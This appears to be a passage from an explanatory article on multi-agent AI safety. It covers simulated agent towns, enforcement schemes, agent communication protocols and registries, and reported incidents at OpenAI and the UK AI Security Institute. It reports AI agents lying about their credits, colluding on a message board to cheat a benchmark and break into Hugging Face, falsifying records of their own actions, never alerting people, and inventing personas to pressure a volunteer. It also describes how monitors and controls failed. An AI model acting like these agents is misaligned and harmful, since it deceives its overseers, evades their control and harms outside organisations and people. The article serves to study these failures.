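The town with no crimes had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent some, while the town's ledger showed that it had credits to spend. The agent exaggerated its need, as the clinic did with gloves, but here the ledger could expose the lie.

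Claude compares better on deceptions per agent per day than on total deceptions. Its ten agents lived for all 15 days, so their 18 deceptions amount to 0.12 per agent per day. The Grok agents all died within four days, so their rate was at least 0.10. Gemini's rate was clearly lower, but the classifier that searched for deception was a Gemini model, and eight of the 16 cases it flagged in the Gemini town could not be checked.

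That classifier also marked some true reports of theft and arson as made up, so it would have penalised agents for reporting crimes. Anyone who plans to have a model read agents' logs risks the same error. The mixed town's official records were also misleading, because they listed a proposal to create a new agent as implemented. The survivors spent days preparing to welcome a member that never appeared.

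The company's report says that Claude agents adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town, and suggests that safe agents can learn bad norms from their peers. But the paper's breakdown attributes only three violations in 8,168 actions to the Claude agents. The Grok agents changed far more, and for the better. Their violations fell from 4.6% of actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, though a single run can't show whether the other agents caused this.

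Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, which builds agents and orchestration systems for businesses, as Tech Monitor notes. The company therefore has a commercial interest in its conclusion that safe models are not enough and that the systems around them need formally verified protections. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the company later ran eight cybersecurity simulations in which agents teamed up to get around restrictions. Eight simulations can show that agents do this, but are too few to estimate how often.

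### Adding a court to the town

The towns had a police station where agents could report crimes, but the reports had no effect. Unenforced rules may do little elsewhere too. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Google DeepMind warned 100 agents working on 71 mathematics problems that it would detect and reject any cheating, but cheating still emerged.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested the effect of enforcement. They used Emergence's published material to rebuild the town with fewer tools and only Grok agents, and ran each simulation for two or three simulated days. Across their 79 main runs, the same setup could produce very different results, so relying on a single run is risky. Crimes ranged from 0 to 33 in three runs with identical rules and no enforcement, and from 2 to 123 in five runs under one system of penalties.

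In one study, victims could report a crime from anywhere, and the software penalised the offender if it could prove the report. A signed record of every action raised the share of proven reports from 42% to 92%, and crime was lower in four of five paired runs. But one agent committed at least 86% of the crimes in each condition, and penalties did not stop it. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

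This is only a limited warning about courts for agents, because the offender's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", so the agent had little reason to care about a penalty. An agent that represents a business and would lose money might respond differently, as the agents in *CoopEval* did when they signed contracts.

Blocking crimes in advance worked better. When software refused every criminal action before it took effect, there were no crimes, whatever the agents intended. But this protection depended on who ran the software. In the last study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the town. An honest host prevented all crime, but a dishonest host let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its own false reports about others. The agents kept filing reports that had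 no effect, and none proposed expelling the host's agents.

When each organisation checked the signed record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the system they were testing, though they registered their plans in advance and published the data. Their agents also had no tools for attacking the system.

The system can refuse an action such as theft because software can recognise it, but it cannot tell whether a permitted message is misleading. If an agent falsely told its neighbours that it had run out of credits, as the Claude agents did, the message would go through, and the neighbours would have to check the ledger or decide whether to believe it.

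## Message standards and incidents in deployed systems

A clinic's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent share a message standard, a published set of rules that lets agents from different companies connect and read each other's requests. Unlike agents in a simulated town, they usually have no program between them that can monitor every action and block it.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) also connects agents to each other, but across an open network with no central authority to verify identities. Agora lets agents negotiate their own message format.

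| Standard | How an agent finds help | Message format | Identity and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | It asks a connected server what tools it offers | Requests to a server, which runs the tool and replies | The server restricts what tools can do and checks permissions after updates |
| A2A | It reads an "agent card" that lists another agent's abilities | Tasks with a recorded status, ending in a finished product | Standard web logins and signed access tokens |
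| ANP | It searches a discovery service, then reads agents' description files | The agents negotiate which format to use | Identifiers that each agent can prove it owns |
| Agora | Other software has to handle this | Shared documents that define a format, which agents can change | Other software has to handle this, and the design assumes cooperative agents |

These standards still leave open how a group such as the four clinics would choose a supplier.

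### One request, step by step

Suppose a clinic's agent uses A2A to ask Alder's agent for the price of 1,000 boxes and whether the gloves passed a leak test.

| Step | What software can verify | What the clinic takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's agent reads Alder's agent card | The card came from the web address it names | The address belongs to the glove company, and the agent can do what the card lists |
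| The two agents log in | Each has a valid token that has not expired | Nobody has stolen the token or hijacked the agent |
| The clinic's agent sends the request | Nobody altered it on the way, and the required fields are there | Alder will use the clinic's details only for this quote |
| Alder's agent marks the task "completed" | The status is one that the standard allows | The agent did the work |
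| The answer arrives: "€8 a box, all tests passed" | It came from the agent that logged in | Alder will honour the price, and the gloves passed |

A signature on the last message would prove who sent it, which could help the clinic in a later dispute, but it would not prove that the message is true. The clinic needs separate evidence for that, such as a report signed by the testing laboratory, and none of the four standards requires one.

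Alder's agent may itself have relied on an unchecked message. If it looked up the leak test through MCP, it accepted whatever the tool returned. Anbiaee and colleagues point out that MCP doesn't require software to confirm which provider a tool belongs to, so an agent connected to several servers can run a tool from the wrong one.

The parts that software can verify may also fail in practice. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) tested two other standards, ACP and CORAL. ACP makes message signatures optional, and without strict settings the researchers could tamper with messages and extract data. CORAL checked messages well, but its public version did not properly control who could connect and what they could do. The researchers recommend combining CORAL's design with compulsory signatures. They judged A2A only from published analyses,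 so their results are not a ranking of all three.

### Registries that act as supervisors

Before a clinic's agent can check who Alder is, it has to find Alder, most simply by looking in a registry. A registry can also record which key belongs to whom, as the theorems on replacing a mediator require for the smallest groups. Some registries do much more than list names, and whoever runs a registry can decide which agents others can find.

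*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studies SAGA, a system in which a central Provider keeps the registry and enforces each owner's rules about who may contact their agents. When the clinic's agent asks to contact Alder's agent, the Provider checks Alder's rules and gives it a one-time key. The two agents use the key to set up a pass that expires after a certain time or number of requests, and then they talk directly. The Provider therefore supervises who may make contact but does not check what the agents tell each other.

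A dishonest Provider could register users without verifying that they are real people, so nobody could trace a harmful agent to its owner. It could also ignore an owner's order to revoke a rogue agent, or allow contact that the rules forbid. SAGA suggests running several copies of the Provider, but the proposed method protects only against copies that crash, not against dishonest ones.

In May 2026, Laws and colleagues proposed four alternatives.

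| Alternative | How it works | Cost compared with SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Full replication | Several copies must agree on every operation, even if some lie | About 1% of the throughput |
| Monitoring | The operator looks for misconduct in network and database logs | About 95% of the throughput |
| Auditing | Agents' owners send test requests and check the answers | About 85% of the throughput |
| Hybrid | Full replication for the most sensitive agents, lighter protection for the rest | At least twice the delay |

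If SAGA could handle 1,000 requests a second, full replication would handle about ten. Monitoring and auditing add far less overhead, but they detect misconduct instead of preventing it, so they can't undo a Provider's leak of its users' details. Monitoring also requires trust in whoever reads the logs. Auditing comes closest to doing without a supervisor, because the owners check for themselves, as the organisations did in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' most successful simulation.

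### When 40% of the agents are malicious

*AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Exchange Protocol, which has no central registry. Each agent keeps its own list of peers and a signed log of past dealings, and shares parts of both with other agents.

1. An agent that cannot finish a task alone picks peers from its list that are relevant, reachable and have a good record.
2. The chosen peer decides what to release. It can share its material, remove private details first, run a tool itself and send only the result, or refuse.
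3. The receiver checks the material before storing it.
4. The receiver rates the help and adds the rating to the log.

The researchers tested the protocol on coding tasks in a simulated network. Malicious agents behaved normally until another agent contacted them, then returned plausible but corrupted material. In the "broadcast" condition, agents asked every peer they knew. The filter was a separate model that screened messages for harmful content.

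| Method | Score lost with 10% malicious | Score lost with 40% malicious | Rate of contact with malicious agents at 40%, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 1.7% | 100% | 33%, 33% |
| A2A with filter | 35.7% | 50% | 33%, 33% |
| Broadcast | 0% | 35% | 40%, 40% |
| Broadcast with filter | 0% | 30% | 40%, 40% |
| AEP | 0% | 3.5% | 50%, 0% |

At first, the AEP agents met malicious peers at least as often as the others did, but they learned to avoid them. The filter judged each message separately and could not learn from a sender's record. Classical agreement protocols cannot withstand a network in which forty per cent of peers are malicious, but each agent needed only to find an honest helper, not to agree with the whole network.

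The exact figures are less reliable than the ranking. Adding a filter to A2A made it far worse at 10%, which suggests that the filter blocked useful material or that the test was too small. Wang and colleagues' standard runs had only six tasks. A2A also leaves content checks to the developers who use it, so its total failure mostly shows what happens when they add none.

The attackers also used fairly simple tactics. They did not build up a good record before cheating or attack the log. An agent also can't learn from receiving bad material until it finds out that the material was bad. It may detect faulty code quickly, but a clinic may not discover a false delivery date until the gloves fail to arrive.

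### A message board that OpenAI did not plan

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden text as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they did not, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

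On July 8, an agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could read its messages and asked them for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in what followed ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the work on the board went into cheating. The agents soon knew how to produce the hidden texts, and they could have passed by submitting what they already had, because OpenAI had not included a check on how they got the texts. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a scorer would check this too. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Over a thousand agents had pooled their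 work for days on the basis of this false belief, and agreeing with one another did not help them detect the error.

The agents found their own ways to do a supervisor's jobs. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others used words such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared work. Once, a shared file disappeared while the only agent allowed to replace it was silent. A teammate with a copy announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. The same convention was useless when another agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and took silence as consent.

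The agents also reinvented message signatures after one accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages between them. But the only thing tying a key to an agent was that agent's first claim to it, and at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

Unlike many agents in the promise games, these agents contributed freely to the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. This was still collusion, because the group was working against the company that ran the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the unauthorised communication to training in which agents learn to work together on a shared task. Such cooperation is often welcome. For example, Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*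 (2026) reports that Hugging Face itself hosts spaces where people's agents coordinate on a shared message board.

Some agents objected. When one asked whether it could email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. OpenAI describes others that refused to take part, but also one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agent treated this as authorisation, although the peer had no authority to give it. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in.

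### Readable afterwards

No agent seems to have alerted a person. The investigators' search found only three to six that considered it, and those thought reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it.

People also missed chances to intervene. According to OpenAI, an internal team had seen message-board activity in late May. In early July, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage, and the repair happened to erase an earlier board. The leaders handling the outage did not know what the board meant, and the agents soon had a new one. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

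OpenAI has monitors that read agents' reasoning, but they were not running during these tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation writes that OpenAI disabled monitoring intentionally, while OpenAI's statement gives no reason. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring.

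The record was also hard to read afterwards. The messages were in abbreviated English, and the agents often understood messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, which cost an estimated $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

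Wijk and colleagues warn that these readers made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The readers were also copies of a model that had taken part. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. A manager with a few hours and no help from such readers would have understood very little of this record.

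### Offers left for later agents

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents coordinating across separate test runs. Its August 2026 *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, which later agents found and used, so the agents could cooperate without running at the same time. Even if an evaluator starts each run with a fresh agent, that agent may still receive messages from earlier ones if their traces remain on the internet.

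In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, based on Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the 8% should not be read as a rate. That agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, which a human reviewer refused.

The behaviour began on July 25, but AISI had no monitor designed to watch the runs in real time. It stopped them on July 28, within about an hour of a security alert. Some prompts had wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but it also broke the rules in runs where it could. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

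### From safe agents to safe groups

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that safety often does not carry over from single agents to groups. A group can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has alone, and it can lack a safety property even when every member has it. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers split the work into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents, so checking any one agent would have revealed only its piece.

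In the OpenAI incident, agents instead justified continuing the attack by pointing out that their peers were doing it. Because copies of one model tend to fail together, the foundation recommends monitors from a different model family.

The foundation admits that nobody knows how strongly the agents influenced each other. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have given it an excuse for something it would have tried anyway. The foundation saw no evidence that any agent had tried to stop the group, but OpenAI's statement, published the same day, describes a few agents that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

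The investigators could not measure the board's effect, which would have required running the same agents on the same tasks with and without it. OpenAI had withdrawn the research model, and most of the transcripts it gave the investigators came from a search for agents that had used the board. OpenAI did find that giving a model the instructions and software used in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure during the benchmark by a factor of more than 100, so the incident is a poor basis for estimating how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

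The foundation also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have ambitious goals, since an agent with a large aim needs more help. It calls the evidence from this incident mixed, because the group aimed only to pass its tests.

OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. This training could have side effects. The foundation reports that after Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, the model lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated market. Those behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model.
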